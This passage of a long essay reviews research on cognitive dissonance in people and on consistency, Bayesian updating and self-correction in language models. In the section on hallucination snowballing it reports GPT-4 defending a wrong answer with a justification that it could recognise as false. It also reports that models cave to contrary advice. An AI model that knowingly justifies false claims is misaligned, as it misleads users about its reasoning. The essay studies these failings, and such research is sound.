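Writing the essay therefore seems to have changed people's opinions, but not in the way either theory predicted. Festinger and Carlsmith mention an older explanation that may fit better. In the 1950s Irving Janis and Bert King found that people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinions more than people who heard a speech or read out a prepared one. They suggested that the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. People could do this whether or not they had agreed to write. It may also be reasonable,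 because a student who spends ten minutes looking for reasons to raise tuition fees might find a good one.

The result has not ended the dispute. Pauer, Linne and Erb replied with a commentary called *From the illusion of choice to actual control*. According to another commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, they called for broader methods and a historical perspective. The way researchers create "choice" is open to criticism, because volunteers in the low-choice group may have known they could leave whenever they liked. If so, both groups would have felt responsible for their essays. The result would then not count against the theory, but the method couldn't test the theory either unless researchers found a way to make some participants feel they had no choice.

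In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) respond to the commentaries by arguing that other studies of dissonance have often had too few participants to detect the effects they tested for, and that researchers have seldom followed open-science practices. Their doubts are mainly about whether this kind of experiment provides reliable evidence. People might still find some inconsistencies unpleasant and change their beliefs as a result, even if essay-writing experiments aren't a good way to show it.

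### Liking what you chose

Jack Brehm's "free-choice" experiments, which began in 1956, were another important source of evidence for dissonance. People rated a set of objects, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rose and the rejected one's fell. Psychologists' explanation was that giving up whatever was good about the rejected object creates dissonance, which people relieve by exaggerating the difference between the two.

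Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that people's ratings of two items could move apart after they choose between them, even if choosing didn't change their preferences. Suppose a woman really values a toaster at 6 and a lamp at 4, but her ratings vary a little each time, and this time she gives both a 5. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 6 and 4. They have moved two points apart, although her choice only revealed the preferences she already had.

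Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, although a version of it holds in a particular case. The toaster example still shows that the old experiments could produce the effect without any change in preferences, even if they don't always do so.

Researchers have since found ways around the problem. One is to add a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. The choice can't have caused any change between those two ratings, so researchers can subtract that change from the one in the main group. Another is to have people choose "blind", without knowing which object is which, so the choice can't reveal what they already preferred. Alós-Ferrer and Shi note that the ratings move apart after blind choices too.

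Johansson and colleagues (2013) used a trick called choice blindness. People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes led them to believe they had chosen the other one. Participants later picked these originally rejected faces more often, and rated them as more attractive when they saw them individually. A hidden preference can't explain this, because people moved towards the face they had liked less.

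Choosing something, or believing that you have chosen it, probably changes how much you like it. But the corrected experiments don't show that discomfort causes the change. The participants in Johansson's experiment may have seen that they had apparently chosen a face and inferred that they liked it, as Bem would predict. Festinger's supporters could reply that giving up the other face made the participants uncomfortable. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure or alter the discomfort.

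### The flood that never came

Festinger's best-known example involved a much more direct conflict between belief and evidence. In 1954 a woman named Dorothy Martin predicted a catastrophic flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter reported that the group then believed more strongly and began trying to recruit others. They argued that this was a way to reduce dissonance, because the believers couldn't undo their commitment to the prophecy but would feel better about it if more people agreed with them.

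Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that nearly the opposite happened. By his account, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the attempts to recruit people stopped. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that he drew on periodicals from the time, one researcher's original notes, and information about the members' later lives.

Kelly also accuses the researchers of influencing what they claimed to observe. He says that they fabricated psychic messages, covertly manipulated the group and interfered in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events. So even if the book had described the members' behaviour accurately, it would be hard to tell how they would have behaved without the researchers. People are more likely to keep an odd belief if others around them seem to share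 it, and some of the people who seemed to share this one were researchers.

Not everyone accepts that Kelly's work overturns the original conclusion, according to a passage from The Debrief quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025). A leader can recant in public while some of her followers go on believing in private. But Kelly says, in a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia, that scholars who studied other groups after failed prophecies generally didn't find what Festinger and his colleagues had described.

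If Kelly is right, Martin's group mostly revised their beliefs as they should under a theory of logical revision. They expected a flood on a certain date, saw that it didn't happen and gave up at least some of what had led them to expect it. A single group without a comparison can't show that people usually respond this way, but the case is no longer evidence that people hold a belief more firmly after it is refuted.

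### GPT-4o changes its rating of Putin

A language model might reproduce whatever pattern dissonance produces in people, because it learns from text that people wrote. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o in late 2024. They asked it to write an essay of about 600 words on Vladimir Putin and then to rate his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. Before the ratings, they told the model that this was an unrelated task and that it should ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions".

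In the first study, with 150 conversations, the model rated Putin higher after writing an essay in his favour, and lower after writing one against him, than after writing one on the normal distribution. The second study, with 900 conversations, also varied whether the model was offered a choice. In half the conversations, the researchers told the model which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that they already had several essays of one kind and needed more of the other. The table gives the second study's average ratings in standard deviations, where 0 is the average of all the conversations.

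| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between the ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays, measured against the variation among answers from a single model, was 1.76 without choice and 2.32 with it. Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by the standards of research on people, but the comparison is misleading. People's opinions of Putin vary far more than GPT-4o's repeated answers do, so the same shift in points on the rating scale would look much smaller in a human study.

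The effect of choice is the more interesting result. Lehr and colleagues recognized that a favourable essay in the model's context might make favourable ratings more likely simply because a language model continues the text it has been given. They thought this "context window effect" should be the same whether or not the model had a choice. Lehr told PsyPost that he had originally expected to find only this effect. The researchers also considered whether the model wrote better essays when it could choose, but adjusting for essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, hardly changed the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o had something that functions like a self, though they don't claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

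Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, disagree. They point out that every answer a language model gives depends on its context, so a "context window effect" can't be an alternative to another kind of effect. Seemingly irrelevant details in a prompt can also change a model's answers dramatically, and offering a choice may be one such detail. In their experiment, the ratings followed the position taken in the essay even when the model hadn't written the essay.

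Lehr and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the model was sentient, and reported new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Even if that evidence holds, it suggests that the model doesn't need to have written the essay for its ratings to shift, but it doesn't explain the more important finding, that the shift was larger when the model had a choice.

Continuing the text could also explain this. When someone freely chooses to praise a politician, what they say next is more likely to be favourable than if their boss had ordered the praise. A model that has learned this pattern from human writing would give higher ratings after a free choice, even without a drive to be consistent. Lehr and colleagues were therefore too quick to assume that a context effect would not depend on choice. The model's training data may also have included many descriptions of dissonance experiments,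 in which choice is supposed to matter. GPT-4o's response to choice was closer to textbook accounts of dissonance than to the results of the 2024 replication, which had thousands of participants.

The language model's shift also lasts for only one conversation, whereas a person whose opinion changes after she writes an essay keeps the new opinion afterward.

### A test of whose choice matters

To find out whether the model treats its own choices differently, researchers could put the same essay into four kinds of conversation. In two, the essay would appear as the model's earlier reply, written either by choice or on instructions. In the other two, it would appear as the work of a newspaper columnist who had either chosen the subject or followed instructions. The researchers would then ask the model for its view of Putin. Because the essay would be the same each time, its quality couldn't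 affect the comparison.

Lehr and colleagues' interpretation would be more plausible if choice increased the shift only for the model's own essay. If choice increased it just as much for the columnist's essay, there would be no reason to suppose the model has anything like a self that it needs to keep consistent. The researchers should also vary the wording of the choices and instructions, in case the effect depends on particular words, and could then repeat the test on newer models.

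Even a result in Lehr and colleagues' favour wouldn't show that the model was reducing anything like discomfort. Bem thought people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, and the model could likewise be inferring from its free choice that it must think well of Putin. Researchers have studied the separate question of how strongly models stick to their own earlier answers in general by using factual questions, where they can check whether the earlier answer was right.

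## Whether ordinary training makes language models consistent

Ordinary training seldom rewards a language model for giving consistent responses, because it usually scores each response separately. Learning to predict text might still make a model more consistent as a by-product, but it could also make the model less consistent.

Training text contains contradictions. If half the documents about Princeton say that Nassau Street runs east–west and half say that it runs north–south, a model that predicts them well has to give each answer a probability of about 0.5. But a rule that covers many cases is easier to learn than a long list of exceptions. Someone who knows how to multiply can predict the right answer to any multiplication problem, while careless mistakes follow no rule and have to be memorized one by one. A model has limited weights and limited training, so it may learn the rule and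 few of the mistakes, which would make its answers more consistent than its training text.

### A majority can contradict itself

A model that follows the majority of authors on each claim may be inconsistent even if every author is consistent. Suppose three authors describe the café in the park. Let p be "the café opens at nine" and q be "the café serves cake".

| | p | q | "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|
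| Author A | true | true | true |
| Author B | true | false | false |
| Author C | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

The majority accepts p and accepts q but rejects "p and q". Voting theorists call this the discursive dilemma. It arises only when three or more claims can't all be true but any smaller set of them could be, as with Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. If three authors each rejected a different one of those beliefs and accepted the other two, each author would be consistent, but a majority would accept all three beliefs.

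A model could also match its credences to the share of authors who accept each claim, which gives 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for "p and q". These credences are coherent because any average of consistent opinions is coherent. The contradiction appears only when the model gives the more probable answer to each question.

### Small models trained on a simulated crowd

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson looked for this effect in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022). They simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, which we can think of as tennis players ordered by height. The simulated authors wrote only what they believed, in an artificial language that could express only that one player was taller or shorter than another. Betz and Richardson then trained 120 small models from scratch, each on the texts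 of one group.

The models' credences came close to the authors' vote shares on claims that most authors had a view about. Some models broke as many as one in five of the constraints tested, such as the rule that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Models tended to break more constraints when the authors' vote shares also broke more, with a correlation of 0.54. But the test was stricter than the axioms of probability. When three claims couldn't all be true, it counted a violation if the two lowest credences added up to more than 1. The doubting Lewis's credences of 2/3 in each claim would fail this test, even though they are coherent.

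The researchers next had each model write texts that started from claims it was confident of, and trained it on what it wrote. For models first trained on texts by groups of 15 authors who disagreed widely and could state only some of their beliefs, the violation rate fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' own texts did not reduce the rate nearly as much. The models had learned to write short arguments from the many in the original texts. When a model argued from its firm beliefs, it sometimes wrote a conclusion it had given little credence, and training on that sentence raised the credence. The simulated world had no true ranking, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models' beliefs also became more accurate.

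A year later, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson checked 60 similar models against the rules of probability. Credences in a claim and its negation added up to 1 from the start, as expected, because they were the probabilities of the two words that could sensibly fill the same blank. The models did poorly on rules for combining several claims until they trained on texts they had generated themselves. When the researchers introduced a claim that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on, models trained this way came to believe it and adjusted other beliefs roughly as conditionalization requires. Without the self-generated texts, the models failed to work the new claim into their other beliefs.

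Betz and Richardson call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". These results are old and come from tiny models with a very simple language, and it remains unclear how many of a modern chatbot's contradictions come from majority opinion.

### Do correct answers have an advantage?

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the mistakes were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, so the training data contained a true rule and a false rule equally often.

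The obvious test is whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, but this test is misleading when there are many possible mistakes. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among ten wrong answers. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any wrong one, although the model has only reproduced the fact that half the solutions were wrong. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the mistakes that the program generating the problems could have made:

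share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(each possible wrong answer))

A model that matches the frequencies in its training text scores 50% on this measure, however many mistakes are possible.

| Weights in the model | Pairwise test, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
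| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than the pairwise result suggests. On a separate set of problems, the figure at this size was 59.4%.

When the training text for a related set of problems contained no mistakes, the smallest model still gave correct answers only 64.1% of the probability and spread the rest over errors that weren't in that text. The 86-million-weight model gave correct answers 99.7%. The low shares for the smaller models therefore don't mean that they favoured mistakes.

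When the false rule was consistent, models of every size showed no preference for the correct answer. They gave it the higher probability in slightly under 50% of pairs, mainly because the false rule produced shorter answers, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When the two answers were equally long, the figure was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Models also didn't favour the original text when half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs had consistent substitutions, with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". They favoured the false rule when it was more common than the true one, giving its answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

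The results were similar in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. The correct answer's share was about 55–57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent false rule, so its advantage didn't grow with size over this range.

In a further test, one digit in the problem determined which of ten amounts was added to the correct product to make the wrong answer. A model could learn this pattern, and the share of the correct answer fell to about 43–45%. But the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that fit the pattern, by about 65% to 35% in the model with 474 million weights, so the models hadn't simply adopted the false system. The share may have fallen because the models became less sure of the arithmetic and gave more probability to other mistakes.

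### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the preprint claimed that models favoured the truth more strongly when the false system was more complicated, but its evidence did not support this. The claim would have supported the idea that models favour whatever is easiest to learn. Correct answers won 47% of pairwise comparisons against one false rule and 79% when each problem drew on one of two false rules. The win rate rose only because the models divided the same probability between two wrong answers. The correct answers' share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In a second experiment, which used a single false rule with up to 64 stored numbers, this share also did not rise as the rule became more complicated.

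Krestnikov withdrew this claim and two others: that models actively favour consistent errors over correct answers, and that the advantage over random errors appears at every model size. Models may still disfavour random errors because general rules are more compact, but these experiments don't establish that.

The second experiment also had an unexplained exception. The simplest false rule gave the same kind of mistake every time, yet the correct answer still had a share of 55.6% at 86 million weights. This rule affected only the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the solution correct. Perhaps a false rule does worse when it is an exception to a true rule that the model needs anyway. If so, the main tests may understate how well training filters out errors in ordinary text, where a false claim usually has to coexist with many related truths. Researchers would have to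 test this separately, and on much larger models, such as Slocum and colleagues' Llama model, which had more than 20 times as many weights as the largest one here.

### Credences that move too little

Larger models do seem to respond to evidence more coherently. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the axioms of probability, determines how evidence should change the odds between two claims. If x is the evidence and c₁ and c₂ are the claims, then:

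P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) = [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)] × [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on sentences such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen". They measured the probability a model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as endings, with and without the remark "I prefer reading social observers" before the sentence. They separately measured the probability of the remark after each author's name.

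Suppose the odds of Austen against Shakespeare start at 1 to 2, and the remark is four times as probable from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader. The odds should then become 2 to 1. A model that reaches only 1 to 1 has doubled the odds instead of quadrupling them, which is half the correct change on a logarithmic scale.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, across 6,460 such comparisons, between the logarithm of the change that Bayes' theorem requires and the logarithm of the change the model makes. It ranged from 0.477 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion weights to 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion, and it closely tracked the logarithm of model size. These models had only been pretrained, so nobody had trained them to update coherently.

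However, a correlation doesn't measure whether the changes are the right size. A model that always updated half as much as it should would still have a correlation of 1. All the models updated too little, and the slopes that Imran and colleagues list are between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be correct. They also acknowledge that the probability of a string of words may not be a good measure of the credence that guides what a model does.

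Larger models with further training can still become less coherent over a long interaction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games in which the models had to infer hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy. Probes of the models' internal states usually gave better estimates of these facts than the models did when asked. But as play continued, the changes in these estimates followed Bayes' theorem less closely.

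### Asking the same question repeatedly

A model's answer to a question gives it no new information about the world. Its credences may shift after it writes an answer, but it shouldn't be able to predict which way they will shift on average. If it expects to be more confident of an answer later, it should be more confident already. This is the martingale condition. If θₙ stands for the model's probabilities for its next answer after it has given n answers, the condition is:

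E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ

Here E is the probability-weighted average over everything the model might answer next, and k is any number of further answers. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B a probability of 0.4. If writing "A" raises the probability of A to 0.7 and writing "B" lowers it to 0.45, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, as required. If writing "B" lowers it only to 0.5, the average is 0.62, so the probability of A rises on average even though the model has received no new information.

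In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one reply. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale condition, and then settled. Settling is necessary for the condition but doesn't prove that the model meets it, because the average could stay steady while some sequences of answers led predictably towards A and others towards B.

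The early drift mostly disappeared when Kim and colleagues first put five independently sampled answers into the prompt. They suggest that the model can use these answers to gauge its uncertainty. If they are right, the model becomes more coherent by reading its own answers, so a user who asks only once doesn't get the benefit.

### Testing probabilities against the axioms

The simplest test of coherence is to ask about a claim and its negation and see whether the probabilities add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026) applied this test in *Beyond Calibration* to 160 items, each of which had exactly one of three labels. For example, a sentence might follow from another sentence, contradict it, or do neither. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it didn't, which made 480 pairs of questions.

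They compared Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's developer, TypeSafe, says it trained the model for calibrated decisions. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways. One method took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, much like Hofweber and colleagues' definition of a model's credence. The other asked Qwen to write down its probabilities.

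| Model and method | Average distance of each pair's total from 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, next-word probabilities | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

The direction of Qwen's error also depended on the method. The model tended to reject both a claim and its negation when researchers used next-word probabilities, and to accept both when they used written ones. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how researchers measure the credences, so a single method can't show how coherent the model is.

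Jev was more coherent, but its errors were still about five times as large as random variation between repeated requests would explain. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, while Qwen's next-word probabilities added up to 0.71.

These totals also leave both models open to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. If each model traded three $1 bets, one on each label, at its average prices, Jev would be sure to lose 14 cents and Qwen 29 cents. Li and colleagues also cite an audit that measured sure losses over 4,749 groups of related questions. Jev's loss was 0.081, and the losses of open language models without special tuning were 0.141 to 0.205.

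Coherent probabilities are of limited use if a model doesn't act on them. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* compares the probabilities that leading models report in medical diagnosis with the actions they choose. It also gives conditions under which the reported probabilities can't be any rational agent's true beliefs. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, choosing the best action given the estimates in a model's internal states would have improved its results about 95% of the time.

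### What comes with size and what takes special training

Imran and colleagues' results are the best evidence that size alone helps, because the models were trained only to predict text. But these models had at most about 15 billion weights, and a 2023 study that the researchers cite found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though other kinds of consistency improved. Li and colleagues mention a more recent comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. GPT-5 also had a great deal of training after pretraining, so we can't attribute this result to size alone.

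Extra training clearly helped in studies that compared the same model before and after it. Betz and Richardson's models broke fewer constraints after they trained on their own texts. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a penalty for drift, which reduced early drift without making its answers less accurate. Jev's advantage is harder to attribute to its training for calibrated decisions, because its design is secret and Li and colleagues compared it with a different model, not an earlier version of itself.

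Training a model to be calibrated also doesn't necessarily make it coherent. A model is calibrated if, for example, the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 are true 70% of the time. It can be calibrated on average and still give probabilities that conflict with each other in individual cases. Li and colleagues cite research in which methods that improved calibration left such conflicts unchanged.

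## How language models stay with or depart from what they have already said

As a language model writes, its input at each step includes everything it has written so far. If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability a language model gives each token after the first depends on the tokens before it, but not directly on whether those tokens were true. In the documents that models learn from, writers usually stick to what they said a sentence earlier, so an early claim is good evidence about what comes next, even if the claim is false. A model that is evenly split on which way Nassau Street runs can name the same direction throughout a conversation, though it is no more likely to be right than if it picked a direction afresh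 each time.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens when a model's first answer is wrong. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 questions: whether a number is prime, whether any senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The questions take several steps to answer, but both models gave "yes" or "no" as their first token more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% and ChatGPT on 39.9%.

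After giving a wrong answer, the models went on to justify it. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. Asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false justifications when checked this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The right answer to these checks was nearly always "no", so a general tendency to say "no" could have raised both figures. Still, the models often seem to have been able to recognize that a justification was false, but to have given it anyway because it fitted their wrong answer.

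Both models did much better when the researchers told them to think step by step before answering, as many newer models do by default. But an error in an early step could still lead to others.

Unsupported claims can cluster more strongly in larger models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined long factual replies from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. An unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and this ratio rose to 2.85 in the largest. The ratio also rose, from 1.08 to 1.71, among replies that contained both kinds of claim, which suggests that the increase isn't only due to topics a model knows nothing about.

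This ratio doesn't measure only snowballing, though. It can go higher when errors are rare. If half the claims that follow a supported claim are wrong, for example, the ratio can't exceed 2. Difficult facts may also cluster in topics the model partly knows, so one error can follow another without being caused by it.

### Answering before the question is complete

In a conversation, a model can commit to an answer before the user has finished explaining the problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. But the user may not yet have mentioned that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

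Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Giving the same pieces together as a list lowered performance by only about 5%, so their wording wasn't the main problem. Results also became much less predictable, and the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their earlier answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had much the same problems. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

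In a further test, GPT-4o scored 90.9 out of 100 on four of the tasks when it received the complete list at the start, 76.6 when the user repeated all the information at the end of a conversation, and 59.1 in a conversation without that reminder. The model had everything it needed in the first two cases, so something already in its context probably made the task harder in the second, perhaps its own wrong answers or just the extra text. Researchers could find out which by deleting the model's replies before giving it the reminder.

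### Standing by an answer and giving in to criticism

Models can also abandon a correct answer as soon as someone disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this together with the tendency to stand by an answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to choose again after seeing advice from a fictional other model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and came with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Researchers can't hide a first answer from people in this way, because people would remember it.

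The main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model's final answer differed from its first 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. After contrary advice, the final answer differed 85.0% of the time when the first was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. When the model could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer.

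We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much the advice should matter. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.8 in its first answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other one. The new credence in the first answer should be:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. But when its answer was hidden, Gemma reduced its confidence after contrary advice by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. In this example, a reduction that large would lower the model's confidence to 0.37, and it would switch. After supportive advice, Gemma changed its confidence by about the right amount. It was swayed even by an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. It switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

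The table shows the average difference between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the correct value. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

The model became too confident when it saw its own answer and lost too much confidence when it received contrary advice. When both happened at once, the errors partly cancelled out and its confidence ended up fairly close to the correct value, so a revision can look sensible even when the process behind it has both errors.

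Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying its visible answer. In a very easy task, the model changed its own visible answers only 8.8% of the time, but when they replaced its answer with a wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was clearly still using the question. In another experiment, they told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference.

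They attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. This is better evidence for such a drive than GPT-4o's essays about Putin, because the experiment varied whose answer it was. But here too the model may only have learned a pattern from its training data, in this case that assistants usually stand by their own answers. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that a similar bias varied greatly with the prompt, might be weaker in larger models, and grew when models seemed to have control over the choice.

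### The same mistake in someone else's words

If a model treats its own answers differently, it may overlook an error there that it would notice elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting identical mistakes, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. He then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer, and calculated a "blind spot":

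blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%, because its recovery rate is 75% lower for its own mistakes. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui wrote or selected the mistakes and inserted them into the replies, so the 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss errors they could correct in everyday use. When he put errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest.

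For a model, correcting a user's mistake differs from correcting its own in more than whose mistake it is. A user's message calls for a reply, but a model that has just written "The answer is 3" can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. He did find that two models' internal activity differed between the two situations, and shifting it towards the pattern for a user's mistake generally led the models to correct more of their own mistakes.

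### When a model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models often write words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" and then go back over what they have written. They had little or no blind spot on Tsui's tests, and some were slightly better at correcting their own mistakes than the user's. Adding "Wait" after the mistake had much the same effect on ordinary models, reducing their blind spot by 89.3% on average without further training. The table shows how often several models recovered from a mistake in their own reply.

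| Model and its reasoning counterpart | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with "Wait" | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without and with reasoning | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, without and with reasoning | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The word "Wait" doesn't identify the mistake, so the ordinary models must already have been able to find it. Tsui thinks their training had given them little practice in going back to correct mistakes. In five common fine-tuning datasets, at least half of the examples contained no words like "Wait". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When he fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot fell by 76%. Almost none of these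 examples were about mathematics, although most of the test problems were, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking.

A model that writes "Wait" has not necessarily detected a conflict. On one set of problems, models used such words almost three times as often after a user's mistake as after the same mistake of their own, so the mistake's presence can't explain the difference. The word may often come from habit, but what follows it can still be a real check. A better test would compare how often a model writes "Wait" after correct steps and after incorrect ones.

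Every reply in Tsui's test also began with a mistake, so the test could not show how often models abandon right answers. In ordinary use, revisiting an answer seldom changes it. *First Try Matters* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and found that reflection after a model had reached an answer mostly confirmed it. Training on examples with more reflection mainly improved the models' first answers, not their ability to correct wrong ones. Slocum and colleagues' reasoning model likewise seldom reversed an early conclusion, even when told to look for contradictions. To tell whether revisiting answers helps overall, researchers need to count the right answers that models abandon as well as the wrong ones they correct.

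### Disowning a word

A model might also compare what it has written with its own earlier internal activity. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a reply by the company's model Claude, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude tended to call the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" to the model's earlier processing, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own, and might invent a reason for choosing it.

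The conversation contained the same words in both cases, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on its internal activity. This could be a simple consistency check, in which the model compares a word with what it had been about to say. The added activity might instead have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation better. A consistency check could detect whether the model had intended an answer, but not whether the answer was true. It also seems unreliable, since in a related experiment where the model had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had added, the best model succeeded only about 20% of the time.

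### Opinions over a long conversation

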